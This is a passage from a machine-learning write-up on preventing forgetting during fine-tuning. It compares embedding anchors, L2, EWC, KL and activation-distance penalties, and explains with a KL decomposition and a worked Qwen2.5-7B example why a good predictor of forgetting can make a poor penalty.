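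At rank 32, gentle training did cause some forgetting, so the embedding anchor had something to prevent. Over three runs, recall on the ten real tasks averaged 78.3% with the anchor and 81.7% without it. The runs varied too much to show that the anchor did harm, but they gave no sign that it helped. The anchor compared embeddings of skills from the new training data, so it may have missed changes that affected other searches.

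The L2 and EWC penalties may also have been very weak. Both formulas divide the total by the number of trainable values, which is probably more than a million here. Unless $\lambda$ is correspondingly large, the penalties barely pull each value toward its starting point. The near-tie therefore supports trying gentler training first, but it is weak evidence about which penalty would work best on a model that forgets badly.

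### Why a good predictor can be a poor penalty

A KL divergence combines changes that the new task requires with changes it does not, as in the earlier example of short and long answers. A proof by Shenfeld and colleagues separates the two. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over answers, $S$ the set of correct answers, and $q$ the distribution of a tuned model that always answers correctly. Then

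$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log\frac{1}{p(S)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot|S)\big).$$

The term $\log\frac{1}{p(S)}$ is the smallest KL possible for a model that is always correct. The other term is zero if the tuned model keeps the original balance among correct answers, and grows as it needlessly favors some of them. The first term is the same for all models that have learned the same task perfectly, so any difference in their KL comes from unnecessary change. This helps explain why KL can predict which of them forgot more.

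A KL penalty penalizes both terms. If the original model almost never gives a correct answer, most of the penalty comes from learning the task. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and a KL strength of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the original odds of success by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that originally succeeded once in 1,000 attempts can reach a 96% success rate, but one that succeeded once in 100,000 attempts can reach only 18%, even with perfect training. The swapped-signs task used supervised training, but it has the same problem because the original model almost never gave the correct answers.

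Penalizing KL on new inputs can also make it a worse predictor of forgetting. In ordinary training, the model's outputs on new and old inputs may change together, so the change on new inputs indicates how much the outputs on old inputs have changed. A penalty on the new inputs can limit the change there without limiting it on old inputs, as in Luo and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs on visual tasks.

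A plain distance between activations treats every direction alike, so many small harmless changes can outweigh a harmful one. Suppose training moves a 3,584-dimensional activation in Qwen2.5-7B by 2 along a harmful direction and by 0.1 along each of the other 3,583, and these smaller changes mostly reflect the new task. The squared distance is $4 + 35.8 = 39.8$, and the harmful change accounts for only a tenth of it. Removing every harmless change would cut the squared distance by 90% but leave the harmful behavior intact.

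This is one reason why LDIFS and the persona vector had such different results, although the LDIFS penalty may also have been too weak. *RL's Razor* did not measure movement along directions tied to the old skill, so its R² of 0.55 for activation distance is weak evidence about methods that target a single direction. The choice of direction also mattered in Zhou and Xie's comparison of projections, where directions chosen from the old skill's activations protected that skill but strong directions of the weights did not.
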